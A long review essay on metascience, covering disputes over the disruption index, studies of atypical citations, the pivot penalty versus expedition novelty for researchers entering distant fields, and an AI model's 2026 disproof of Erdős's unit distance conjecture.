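Other surveys of breakthroughs found that replacement plays a smaller role. According to *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a 2024 study by Krauss found that virtually all of 761 major breakthroughs developed cumulatively. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, quote a similar finding by Wuestman and colleagues that most breakthroughs address "an already existing question" and fit the current literature. That finding is compatible with breakthroughs coming from within a field, since they may add to its existing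 ideas.

### Atypicality and disruption in 41 million papers

Li and colleagues studied 41 million journal articles and found that those with more atypical references tended to be less disruptive. The pattern held in each broad area of science, period, team size and citation level they examined. It also held when they replaced atypicality with the greatest distance between any two fields that a paper cites.

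To rule out the possibility that some scientists prefer both conventional sources and disruptive projects, Li and colleagues compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed. The versions were 2.5 years apart on average, and nearly all the pairs had no citing papers in common. When a work became more atypical between versions, its disruption score tended to fall, by 0.0009 for each unit of atypicality. The threshold for the top 5% of papers by atypicality is 23.4, so a paper that rose from zero to that level would lose about 0.02. This is tiny on a scale from −1 to +1, but most papers score so close to zero that it could change a paper's ranking substantially.

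Longer reference lists could explain some of this fall. In one pair, the conference paper had 11 references and the journal article had 47. If each later paper citing the work has a 2% chance of also citing any given reference, about 80% of those papers would cite the short version without citing any of its references, but only 39% would do so for the long version. That difference is enough to turn a positive score negative, even if the idea is the same. Longer lists are also likely to reach more distant fields, and the greatest distance between cited fields cannot shrink as an author adds references. None of the comparisons by field, period, team size or citations holds the number of references constant.

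Li and colleagues then tested whether displacement happens within a topic. For 136,831 papers with at least 500 citations, they used a language model to compare each paper's title and abstract with those of its most-cited reference. Among papers with positive disruption scores, similarity rose by 65 percentile points from the lowest to the highest disruption rank. The rise was 29 points after controls for shared subfield, the gaps in citations and years, and other factors.

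This is the most direct support for the view, but it has two weaknesses. First, strongly consolidating papers were also close in topic to their most-cited reference, so working on the same topic as a famous paper seems to go with extending it as well as with replacing it. Second, the formula favours references that are close in topic, so a paper that borrows a popular tool from a distant field will look undisruptive however original it is. One of their examples, a 2019 study of bird migration, has a disruption score of 0.000051, and its most-cited reference is a famous statistics paper. Researchers in every field cite that paper, which makes N_c so large that no study of birds could score well while citing it.

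High scores don't guarantee importance, either. Another of their examples is a 1972 paper that improved a method for identifying the chemicals in lichens. It scored 0.31, in the top 1%, because it replaced the 1970 version. It did the same job better, as the displacement view requires, but few people would call it a breakthrough.

New methods seem to displace their predecessors more often than new theories do. Among highly cited papers, methods averaged 0.032 and theories 0.013. Li and colleagues quote Leahey and colleagues, who think methods disrupt because they are "so portable" and have unexpectedly broad applications. If so, some of the most disruptive work crosses field boundaries after publication, even if it drew on sources from its own field. The findings on how long methods last are less settled. Li and colleagues now report that leading theories stay among the most cited for longer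 than leading methods, but an earlier version of the research, Li, Lin and Wu (2025), *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, concluded that methods were harder to displace.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

*New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2022) reported that unusual combinations make disruption more likely. It found that 61% of highly atypical papers disrupted earlier work, compared with 36% of conventional ones. Two of the three researchers later co-wrote *Innovation by Displacement*.

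The two studies differ mainly in which of a paper's journal pairs they used. The 2022 study used the median pair, so a paper was highly atypical only if at least about half its pairs were rare. Only 2.3% of papers qualified. The 2025 study used the 10th percentile, which a few unusual references can push below zero. A chemistry paper with 28 ordinary references and two from distant fields could therefore be conventional in the first study and atypical in the second.

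Li and colleagues say that the earlier work blurred the distinction between novelty and conventionality. But both results could be right. Adding a few distant references to a conventional paper may slightly reduce its disruption score, while the rare papers with no conventional core more often become starting points for later work. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because later researchers will probably cite a paper's references too if they form a tight cluster, but will cite the paper alone if the references are scattered, since it may be the only thing that connects them.

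A high disruption score can mean that a paper prevailed over competing ideas within a topic or that it started a new topic, where there may have been no dominant idea to replace. Only the first is displacement in Li and colleagues' sense.

Neither relationship is strong. In the 2022 study, the correlation between conventionality and disruption was −0.05, so each accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the other. The difference between 61% and 36% comes from comparing a very unusual group of papers with the rest.

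Both studies use Watson and Crick's DNA paper as an example. Lin and colleagues treat it as atypical because its recorded references pair the *Journal of Geophysical Research* with the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, and a Canadian chemistry journal with a meteorological one. A very short paper on the structure of DNA has no obvious reason to cite meteorology, so these pairs may be errors in the database. In the 2025 data, the paper's atypicality is 0.71, barely above zero.

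Lin and colleagues also found that disruption takes a long time to show. The DNA paper's score was 0.2 in 1953, nearly 0.8 ten years later and 0.96 by 2018. For papers from 1970, scores typically took about ten years to reach 80% of their final value. Researchers who cite a paper soon after it appears tend to cite its sources as well, while those who cite it decades later often don't. A score can therefore rise just because a paper stays in use, and the scores of recent papers are provisional.

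### The dispute over the index

The disruption index became widely known in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science was becoming less disruptive. The average score had fallen by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, according to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026). Li and colleagues cite the decline as a sign that researchers now extend ideas more often than they replace them.

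Critics think that much of the decline comes from the data. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) attributes it to the growth of reference lists, which lowers scores as described above for the two versions of one paper. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to papers for which the database has no references. With no listed references for later papers to cite, N_b and N_c are both zero and D is exactly 1. Older records are more likely to have missing references, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

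*Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues in August 2026, with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, reports that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. The published critique's title makes a more cautious claim, that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that the decline remained large when Park's team used the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model. It also says that one in five works in the critics' sample isn't research. These works include obituaries and children's books, which have no references because such works don't need them.

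Part of the disagreement comes from the two teams using different databases. Park's team used Web of Science records that they weren't allowed to share, so Holst and colleagues had to use another source. In October 2026, Curry wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved, but saw signs of a possible compromise.

The displacement view does not depend on disruption declining. Empty reference lists are a minor problem for the negative correlation between disruption and atypicality, since a paper with no references has no journal pairs to score. The growth of reference lists is a more serious problem because it could affect both measures at once.

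Larrègue and Gingras object to the index. If only three later papers count toward a paper's score, and two cite it without citing its references while the third cites both, the paper scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. That would put it in the top 1% in the data from Li and colleagues. They also calculated the share of papers with positive scores by country, using data from a 2026 article on scientists' ages. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or underfunded systems may have different citation habits, or may cite local work instead of widely cited international references.

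These objections mean that a paper's score is of little use for judging that paper. Averages over millions of papers can still be useful if the errors are unrelated to whatever one is comparing, but citation habits differ by field, country and decade. The index measures a shift in what people cite, which can happen for many reasons besides a better idea.

### Evidence from patents and Nobel Prizes

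Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili found support for local search in 2015 without using the disruption index. According to the earlier version of Li and colleagues' research, Kaplan and Vakili studied 2,384 US nanotechnology patents. They identified the patents that started new topics using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. These patents were more likely to come from search within a domain than from combining distant or diverse knowledge.

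Kaplan and Vakili also separated new ideas from economic value, which citations to patents tend to reflect. This could explain why recombination looks better in studies that count citations. Distant combinations may produce useful applications, while new lines of work more often start with people who know a domain well. But starting a topic doesn't necessarily displace an old idea, so their result supports the claim that breakthroughs come from within a field more than the claim that they replace existing ideas. Nanotechnology also draws on physics, chemistry and engineering, so a local search within it may still cross department boundaries.

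Most of the 108 Nobel papers in the study drew little interest outside the field of the award, which seems to support this view too. However, the study only tracked who used the work. A biologist could borrow a method from physics and publish a result that only biologists cite. That paper would count as contained within biology, even though its main idea came from physics.

Prizes are also defined by discipline. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or computing, so Turing's paper could hardly have won one. A prize's label can be misleading too. The 2012 chemistry prize rewarded research on cell receptors, including a 1986 paper with 984 citations, of which 832 came from the life sciences and only 17 from journals focused on chemistry.

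Nobel papers average 0.10 on the disruption index, according to Li and colleagues, well above the threshold for the top 5%, but some score far lower. David Baltimore shared a Nobel Prize for showing that genetic information can pass from RNA to DNA as well as the other way. His 1970 paper scores −0.47, among the most consolidating 1%. Lin and colleagues describe the discovery as a single step beyond what biologists already knew, and Howard Temin published the same finding in the same issue of *Nature*. Baltimore's sources were also very conventional, so his paper fits the idea that great work can come from within a field, but not the idea that it has to replace earlier work.

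## Do researchers do better or worse when they enter a distant field?

Two studies have opposite results. In one, the papers published in journals furthest from their authors' usual ones were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to become hits. In the other, the papers whose sources differed most from those in their authors' earlier work became hits less than a third as often as the papers whose sources differed least. Each study covers millions of papers, so chance can't explain the disagreement.

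### Surprising papers and long expeditions

Shi and Evans (2023) report the favourable result in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*. They built a model that predicts which combinations of ideas researchers will publish next, and counted a paper as surprising if the model gave it a low probability.

The model treats each paper as a set of items, which are either its keywords or the journals it cites. Every item i has a list of shares, θ_i, that add up to 1 and describe how far the item belongs to each of several hidden dimensions. These dimensions largely correspond to scientific fields. Each item also has a popularity, r_i. The expected number of papers that combine a set of items h is

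λ_h = Σ_d (Π θ_id) × Π r_i (summed over dimensions d, with products over the items i in h)

Suppose there are only two dimensions and all items are equally popular. Two journals with shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) fit together well, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the second journal has shares of (0.1, 0.9) instead, the sum is 0.18, so a paper that cites both is more surprising.

Shi and Evans fitted the model to the papers published up to a given year and tested it on the next year's. When they gave it a real set of biomedical keywords and a random set of the same size, it ranked the real one as more likely 98% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since randomly chosen medical keywords usually make little sense together.

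A paper has high content novelty if it combines keywords in a surprising way, and high context novelty if it cites a surprising combination of journals. The two scores are almost uncorrelated. The 1997 paper that introduced an improved version of BLAST, a program that searches databases of proteins and DNA, was in the 97th percentile for context novelty, because it drew on both computing and biology, but only in the 15th for content novelty. A 1985 paper on Fura-2, a dye that glows and binds to calcium, was in the 99th percentile for both.

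In this study, a hit paper is one in the top 10% by citations among papers from the same year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contents about twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that scored highest on both measures were hits.

But Nobel Prize papers had high content novelty and below-average context novelty. Shi and Evans think this is because prizes come from disciplinary communities, which undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. It could also be that citations overvalue such work, since users cite a tool like BLAST even if it barely changes what they believe.

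So far these scores describe papers. To study the people who write them, Shi and Evans used three more:

- **Career novelty** is how surprising it is that one scientist has published in a particular set of journals.
- **Team novelty** is the same for all the journals in which the members of a team have published.
- **Expedition novelty** is the distance between a team's earlier journals and the journal that publishes its new paper.

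Expedition novelty is the average of

1 − θ_i · θ_v

over the team's earlier journals i, where v is the journal of the new paper and θ_i · θ_v is the sum of θ_id × θ_vd over all dimensions. If all of a team's earlier journals belong purely to physics, a paper in another pure physics journal scores 0 and a paper in a pure biology journal scores 1.

In biomedicine, the chance of a hit rose gradually with career and team novelty but much faster with expedition novelty, and the most surprising expeditions produced the 3.5-fold increase. The relationship was even stronger in physics. In patents, expedition novelty was not significantly related to hits, perhaps because patent examiners don't enforce the boundaries between fields.

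Career and team novelty scores partly measure how much people have published, which may have weakened the results for both measures. Each extra journal multiplies the terms in the formula by shares that can't exceed 1, so the scores can only stay the same or go up as people publish in more journals. Expedition novelty avoids this because it is an average.

In *The Social Abduction of Science*, Duede and Evans (2021) explain why expeditions might work. Insiders know their field well enough to notice when a result is strange. In 1895, for example, Wilhelm Röntgen knew that cardboard should block cathode rays, so he realised that something else was making a screen across his laboratory glow. But insiders are often the least likely to know the idea that would explain an anomaly, because that idea belongs to another field. An outsider may already know it. On this account, discoveries come from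 conversations between insiders and outsiders, and the same scientist can be an insider in one field and a useful outsider in another.

The data are compatible with this explanation but don't test it directly, because an expedition score shows where a team published, not whether an outsider solved an insider's problem. Shi and Evans call for experiments to establish whether expeditions cause the higher impact.

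### The pivot penalty

The unfavourable result comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals its author cited over the previous three years. The size of the pivot is

Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (|R_new| |R_old|)

where each R lists how many references went to each journal. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists.

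Suppose an author's recent papers have three references to journal A and four to journal B, and the new paper has three to A, none to B and four to journal C. These counts form the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), each of length 5. Their cosine similarity is 9 / 25 = 0.36, so the pivot is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The pivot would be 0 if the new paper cited only A and B, in the old proportions, and 1 if it cited neither. For a paper by several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' pivots.

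Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the pivot scale. One, who had worked on bat viruses and a related coronavirus, had a pivot of 0.18. Another, who moved from vaccines for HIV and influenza to a vaccine for the new virus, scored 0.51. The third, who had mostly modelled crime statistics before writing about forecasting the epidemic, scored 0.95.

Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, those with larger pivots tended to have lower impact. The share of papers in the top 5% by citations for their field and year fell from 7.4% among those with the smallest pivots to 2.2% among those with the largest. Average citations fell from about 30% above the mean for the field and year to about 55% below it.

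Papers that move far from a researcher's earlier work are less likely than others to become extremely highly cited. The tenth of papers with the largest pivots supplies only about 2.7% of the top 0.1% by citations, 73% less than the 10% expected if pivot size made no difference.

The penalty is also widespread. In 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, impact fell as pivots grew. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of papers and include visual arts and some small parts of computer science, where journals don't reliably reflect what people read. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty among US patents, and investors valued high-pivot patents less on the day they were issued.

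High-pivot papers had more tail novelty than other papers but far less median conventionality, meaning they had less of the familiar core that helps readers absorb new ideas. The penalty was just as large when Hill and colleagues compared only papers in a very narrow band of conventionality, so something other than unfamiliar combinations must be causing it.

### Testing the penalty

People who make large pivots may simply be weaker researchers, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author from 2005 to 2010. The table shows the estimated fall in the chance of a hit as the pivot goes from 0 to 1.

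| Papers compared | Fall in chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| All papers | 7.5 percentage points |
| By the same author | 4.1 points |
| By the same author in the same journal | 3.1 points |

Differences between authors thus account for nearly half of the raw penalty. Comparing papers within the same journal removes about a quarter of the remainder, which suggests that distant work has trouble getting into the journals where hits usually appear. Neither the journal's prestige nor constant differences in authors' ability can explain the rest.

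Researchers might still put less effort into distant projects. A statistician who helps with one medical paper counts as making a large pivot without really entering medicine. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed people to move, and used retractions. When a journal withdraws a paper, researchers building on it have a reason to move to another area, even though they did nothing wrong.

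They compared about 165,000 researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's pivots rose by 0.025 relative to the second group's, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivots rose by 0.037 and the chance of a hit fell by 0.7 points.

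If pivoting caused the whole fall, then by these figures a pivot of 1 would mean a drop of 16 to 19 percentage points, several times the penalty within one author's papers. Forced moves may be worse than chosen ones, but a retraction can also hurt researchers in other ways. They lose part of the foundation for their work, and readers may lose interest in the whole topic.

A smaller test in psychology gives more reason for doubt. In 2015, a large project tried to repeat 100 published studies, and 64 failed. The 843 researchers who had relied on those studies then made slightly larger pivots, by 0.014, and their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. Scaled up in the same way, a full pivot would reduce the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that the failed replications did damage unrelated to changing direction.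 Both events are better evidence that a penalty exists than of how large it is.

COVID-19 attracted researchers to a new subject instead of driving them from an old one. Scientists from almost every field wrote about it, and again those who moved further did worse, regardless of team size or whether they had a grant. Since these papers were too recent to have many citations, Hill and colleagues judged them by how often their journals had published hits in the past. The penalty appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers from 2020. Some of these fields had few COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise, but newcomers may also do better on a problem that has few established experts.

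Distant work is also harder to publish. Among about a million preprints posted from 2015 to 2018, almost all those with the smallest pivots later appeared in a journal or similar outlet, while those with the largest pivots appeared there about 35% less often. If the same rates held for papers in general, about 1.4% of the most distant manuscripts would become hits (2.2% × 0.65), roughly a fifth of the rate for the nearest ones.

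An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes evaluations of research, was concerned that the rewards for pivoting might come later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that Hill and colleagues had used journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues have fairly good answers to the first and last concerns. The penalty remains when they replace the journals with 154 fields, and it is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years. Ten years should be long enough to detect slow recognition of the kind that Wang and colleagues found for novel papers, which began to pull ahead in their fourth year.

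The choice to measure success by citations matters more. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) summarises research by Yang on 1.4 million scientists, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in topic switching made a paper 39% more likely to be disruptive. Similarly, *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) found that teams with more first-time authors wrote more disruptive papers but received fewer citations overall. First-time authors are new to publishing but not necessarily to the field, so they are at most a rough comparison for researchers who switch fields. Still, work by newcomers may more often start a separate line of research, even if fewer people cite it.

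### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in what they call distance and in what they call success.

| | Shi and Evans | Hill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | From the team's earlier journals to the one that publishes the new paper | From the journals the author recently cited to those the new paper cites |
| Hit paper | Top 10% of its year | Top 5% of its field and year |
| Main sample | About 10 million biomedical papers | 25.8 million papers from all fields |
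| Hit rate of the most distant papers | 3.5 times the average | Less than half the average |

The studies measure distance differently, which could explain their conflicting results. A physicist who applies familiar physics to a biological problem, cites mostly physics and publishes in a biology journal has a small pivot but a long expedition. One who draws on unfamiliar biology literature and publishes in a physics journal has a large pivot but a short expedition. Researchers may benefit from taking what they know to a new audience, but not from relying on what they have only just learned.

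One of Hill's comparisons fits this inference. When the same author publishes twice in the same journal, the two expeditions are about equally long, but the paper with the larger pivot still does worse. This suggests that unfamiliar sources hurt a paper in themselves. Neither study reports a comparison of papers with equal pivots but expeditions of different lengths, which would show whether a distant audience has a separate benefit.

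But the two kinds of distance probably occur together more often than this explanation allows. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite journals similar to the one they publish in far more heavily than dissimilar ones. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal will usually cite a lot of biology, if only because reviewers expect it, and so will also have a large pivot. The researcher who went from crime to COVID-19 probably used some familiar mathematics, but the pivot was still 0.95.

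General journals may cause part of the disagreement. If a journal such as *Nature* belonged equally to ten dimensions, its share of each would be 0.1, and the formula would give an expedition novelty of 0.9 to any team that published there, even one that had never published anywhere else. Real journals won't divide so evenly, but papers in prestigious general journals will still tend to score as long expeditions. These papers also receive many citations, for reasons unrelated to how far their authors moved from their usual fields. How much this effect contributes to the 3.5-fold increase is unknown.

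Another part may come from how the studies define hits. Shi and Evans compare each paper with all others from the same year in their database, so papers in heavily cited areas have an advantage. If researchers move towards those areas more often than away from them, long expeditions will seem more successful than they are. A specialist in a rarely cited branch of medicine could have a better chance of a hit with an ordinary cancer paper than with an excellent paper in their own field. Hill and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing papers within fields. However, neither study tests the assumption that researchers tend to move towards heavily cited areas.

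Shi and Evans themselves suggest that peer review matters. They studied only published papers, and they expect that the impact of novel work depends on the scepticism it had to overcome. If reviewers are stricter with outsiders, only the best of their papers will get through. Invented numbers show how strong the effect could be:

| | Attempts | Published | Hits | Hits per published paper | Hits per attempt |
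|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Outsiders | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 3% |

A researcher would have a better chance of a hit in their own field than in a distant one, even though outsiders would look three times as successful to someone who saw only the published papers.

A strict filter can't explain the pivot penalty, because Hill's main data also consist of published papers. If filtering were the main influence on them, the few distant papers that got through should have done better than the rest, as in the table, but they did worse. Counting rejected work would make the penalty larger.

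The preprints also suggest that journals reject a much smaller share of manuscripts than in the example. If journals reject a third of distant manuscripts but never a future hit, the hit rate among published papers will be 1.5 times the rate among all attempts, far less than 3.5. This estimate is rough because it applies to pivots, not expeditions, and people may never post their least promising work. But peer review alone probably doesn't explain the success of long expeditions.

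No single explanation fully reconciles the two studies. The penalty found by Hill and colleagues is probably the better guide for a researcher considering a distant field, because they compared near and distant papers by the same people, while Shi and Evans compared different teams. Shi and Evans's expedition result is more useful for showing where highly cited papers come from. Both results could be true if most newcomers struggle and a few bring a field something valuable that it lacked.

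### When outsiders have an advantage

Some evidence suggests that outsiders do well when a field has an opening for them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, examines 452 early deaths of leading life scientists. It compares the small research areas they worked in with similar areas whose leaders lived.

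After a leading scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. These additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from researchers new to the area. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive.

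The timing of an early death has little to do with how promising outsiders' ideas are, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of careers. It shows that something other than the difficulty of learning the subject had kept outsiders away, since they didn't suddenly learn faster when the leader died. But the areas were very small, so many of the newcomers may have come from neighboring ones, and they chose to enter. The result therefore doesn't mean that a typical scientist would gain from moving to a distant field.

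Companies have also used outsiders deliberately. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The companies posted the problems on the website InnoCentive, offered a prize, and judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them. More than 12,000 scientists showed interest. Those who said the problem was further from their own expertise were more likely to win. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani see as another advantage of being outside the scientific establishment.

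They attribute the result to differences in how people represent a problem. A circle centred on the origin is easy to describe in polar coordinates, where its radius is constant, but harder in Cartesian ones, and the reverse is true of a rectangle. Likewise, a problem that chemists can't solve may be easy for someone who doesn't see it as chemistry. In one case, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve a problem that a company's chemical engineers had long been stuck on.

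The contests avoid several obstacles that newcomers face in ordinary research. Blind judging keeps a newcomer's lack of reputation from counting against them. The company has defined the problem and knows what would count as a solution, so the newcomer doesn't have to learn which questions are worth asking. Scientists who have nothing to offer lose almost nothing by ignoring the problem.

The problems posted in contests also tend to be the ones that suit outsiders best. If a company's experts could have solved a problem with their field's standard methods, they would usually have done so and never posted it. Other people with the same training are likely to fail on the posted problems for the same reasons. Distance can therefore be an advantage on these problems, even if insiders solve most problems more easily. Jeppesen and Lakhani also relied on solvers' own assessments of distance, and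 winners may remember the problem as further from their field than it was.

Keeping to the same topic can also become a disadvantage when a field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Scientists who persisted with their topics received fewer citations than others working on the same topic in the same year and at the same conference. After the Soviet collapse, by contrast, specialists did better than generalists in the fastest-moving areas of mathematics. One plausible explanation is that the Soviet results added to what the specialists already knew, while deep learning made many older methods obsolete. Teodoridis and colleagues had warned that specialists might lose their advantage in such a case.

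Changing topics may be worthwhile if it helps a scientist keep a laboratory open, even when it lowers the chance of a highly cited paper. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studies American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and had more trouble getting funding as relations between the countries worsened. Many changed topics, and those who made larger changes tended to get fewer citations. But those who kept their old topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without Chinese collaborators.

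### Whether the most productive scientists escape the penalty

Even if millions of researchers do worse on average when they move between fields, a group of them could do just as well. The most productive scientists are the obvious place to look for one.

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng and colleagues (2019) found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average in roughly the first twelve years of their careers and more than average after that. They grouped each scientist's papers into topics according to whether the papers shared references, and counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers belonged to different topics. The pattern remained when they left out productive scientists with few citations.

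This doesn't show that switching made them productive, since success may have given them the freedom to switch. Many of the switches are also small, between topics that are separate in one person's list of papers but belong to the same field.

Specialisation seems to matter less for prolific researchers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a researcher's specialisation was associated with about 26% more citations per paper. The benefit was smaller for people who published more and for those further into their careers, but specialising did not reduce citations at any career stage in the data. So established scientists seem to lose less by being broad, but there is no sign here that they gain from it.

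Hill and colleagues give mixed evidence on seniority. Across all authors, the penalty grew slightly with each year since a person's first paper. But when they compared papers by the same author, the penalty was 5.0 percentage points in the first three years of a career and 3.1 points after ten or more, a difference that could be due to chance. A substantial penalty remained after they controlled for the impact of authors' earlier papers, so weak authors aren't responsible for all of it. This control can't show, however, whether the penalty is smaller for the very best researchers.

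The difference between experience and specialisation may explain how some researchers can work broadly without doing worse. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, compares a postdoctoral researcher whose five papers are all on heart transplants with a professor who has 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other subjects. The postdoc is more specialised, but the professor knows more about heart transplants. Among nearly a million biomedical papers, a team's experience in the topic predicted whether its paper would be in the top 5% by citations much better than its specialisation did.

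A very productive scientist can therefore be experienced in several fields at once. Gaining that experience still takes years of work in each field, and the research that Alnor reviews suggests that successful people tend to gain it one field at a time. The computer scientists with the greatest impact worked on diverse topics over their careers but concentrated on one or two in any period. The study of biomedical specialisation also found that citations rose when researchers specialised within three-year periods and changed topics between them.

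Any penalty for entering a distant field may fall mainly on the first papers after the move. Evidence from the start of research careers fits this. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university, 38.5% of them from people whose previous degree was in a different subject. After controls for grades and other factors, an applicant with an average-sized change of subject was 5.3% less likely to get in. Those who enrolled took longer to graduate, but they published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most cited fifth of their year.

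Doctoral students spend years learning their new subject, so they may catch up where a visiting professor doesn't. The university had also turned away some of the weaker applicants, which could hide a disadvantage among people who change subject. Xiang, David and colleagues found signs that a recommendation from someone in the new field removed most of the admissions penalty, although the result was not statistically significant with their main measure.

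The pivot measure would miss much of what happens after a successful move. It compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so a scientist who settles in a new field has large pivots at first and small ones later. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they used everything an author had published before, but that longer record also comes to include the new field. Delbrück had been working on phages for several years before the fluctuation test in 1943, so the test, one of the most famous contributions by a physicist to biology, might not count as much of a pivot on a three-year comparison.

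## Do AI systems that do research draw on distant fields?

A language model trained on much of the scientific literature doesn't need years of study to learn a second field, so one of the main reasons people specialise hardly applies to it. AI systems could therefore draw on distant fields, but this doesn't mean that they do, or that it helps them. Mathematics is a good place to check, because a proof has to show the tools it uses, and experts have traced the origins of the tools in several AI proofs from 2026.

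### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The question belongs to discrete geometry, which studies arrangements of points, lines and other simple shapes. Erdős found an arrangement based on a square grid and conjectured that no other could do much better. If he was right, then for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs would be smaller than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough.

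In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a shorter version of the proof and comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

Erdős's grid already uses some number theory. We can write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, called a Gaussian integer if a and b are whole numbers. Two grid points are √65 apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical distances add up to 65, and 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Changing the signs and order of the numbers in these sums gives 16 directions, so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1.

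Erdős got more directions by replacing 65 = 5 × 13 with a product of more primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime doubles the number of directions but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. This gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, and c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems from algebraic number theory. These systems, called number fields, come from adding solutions of polynomial equations, such as √5, to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a number field measures how much is added. Erdős had used more and more primes with one number field, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used number fields of higher and higher degree.

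1. In a suitable number field of degree 2f, each number has f complex coordinates. The field's version of the whole numbers forms a regular lattice in a space with f complex dimensions.
2. A prime can split into factors in a larger number system. In the Gaussian integers, for example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. In the model's number fields, a fixed prime splits into more factors as the degree rises. They produce a set U of numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1, and U grows exponentially with f.
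3. Take all the points of a suitably scaled lattice inside a bounded region. Adding any member of U to one of them gives a lattice point in a slightly larger region.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. The points now lie in an ordinary plane, and any two that differed by a member of U are exactly one unit apart.

This gives at most B^f points and at least ½A^f pairs, where A and B are constants. If A > B > 1, then

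pairs ≥ ½ × (points)^(log A / log B)

and the exponent stays the same distance above 1 however large f becomes. The difficulty is getting A above B, because the lattice could become sparser as the degree rises and cancel the gain from U. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 supplies an endless tower of number fields in which this doesn't happen. In the shorter proof, the exponent is above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed excess at all.

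### How far the model had to go

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the proof as bringing in ideas from "a distant branch of math". Algebraic number theory and discrete geometry have different experts. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, knew the relevant number theory well but had little experience with the unit distance problem. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem but didn't know enough number theory to assess the proof in detail.

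The ideas were more closely related than the experts' specialties suggest. The Gaussian integers are the simplest case of what the model used, and Thomas Bloom calls the new construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. Mathematicians had used similar towers of number fields since the 1980s to design codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like 2^k + t, since an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample and the second to generalise the best known construction. A third, which Will Sawin proposed, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the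 primes small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short.

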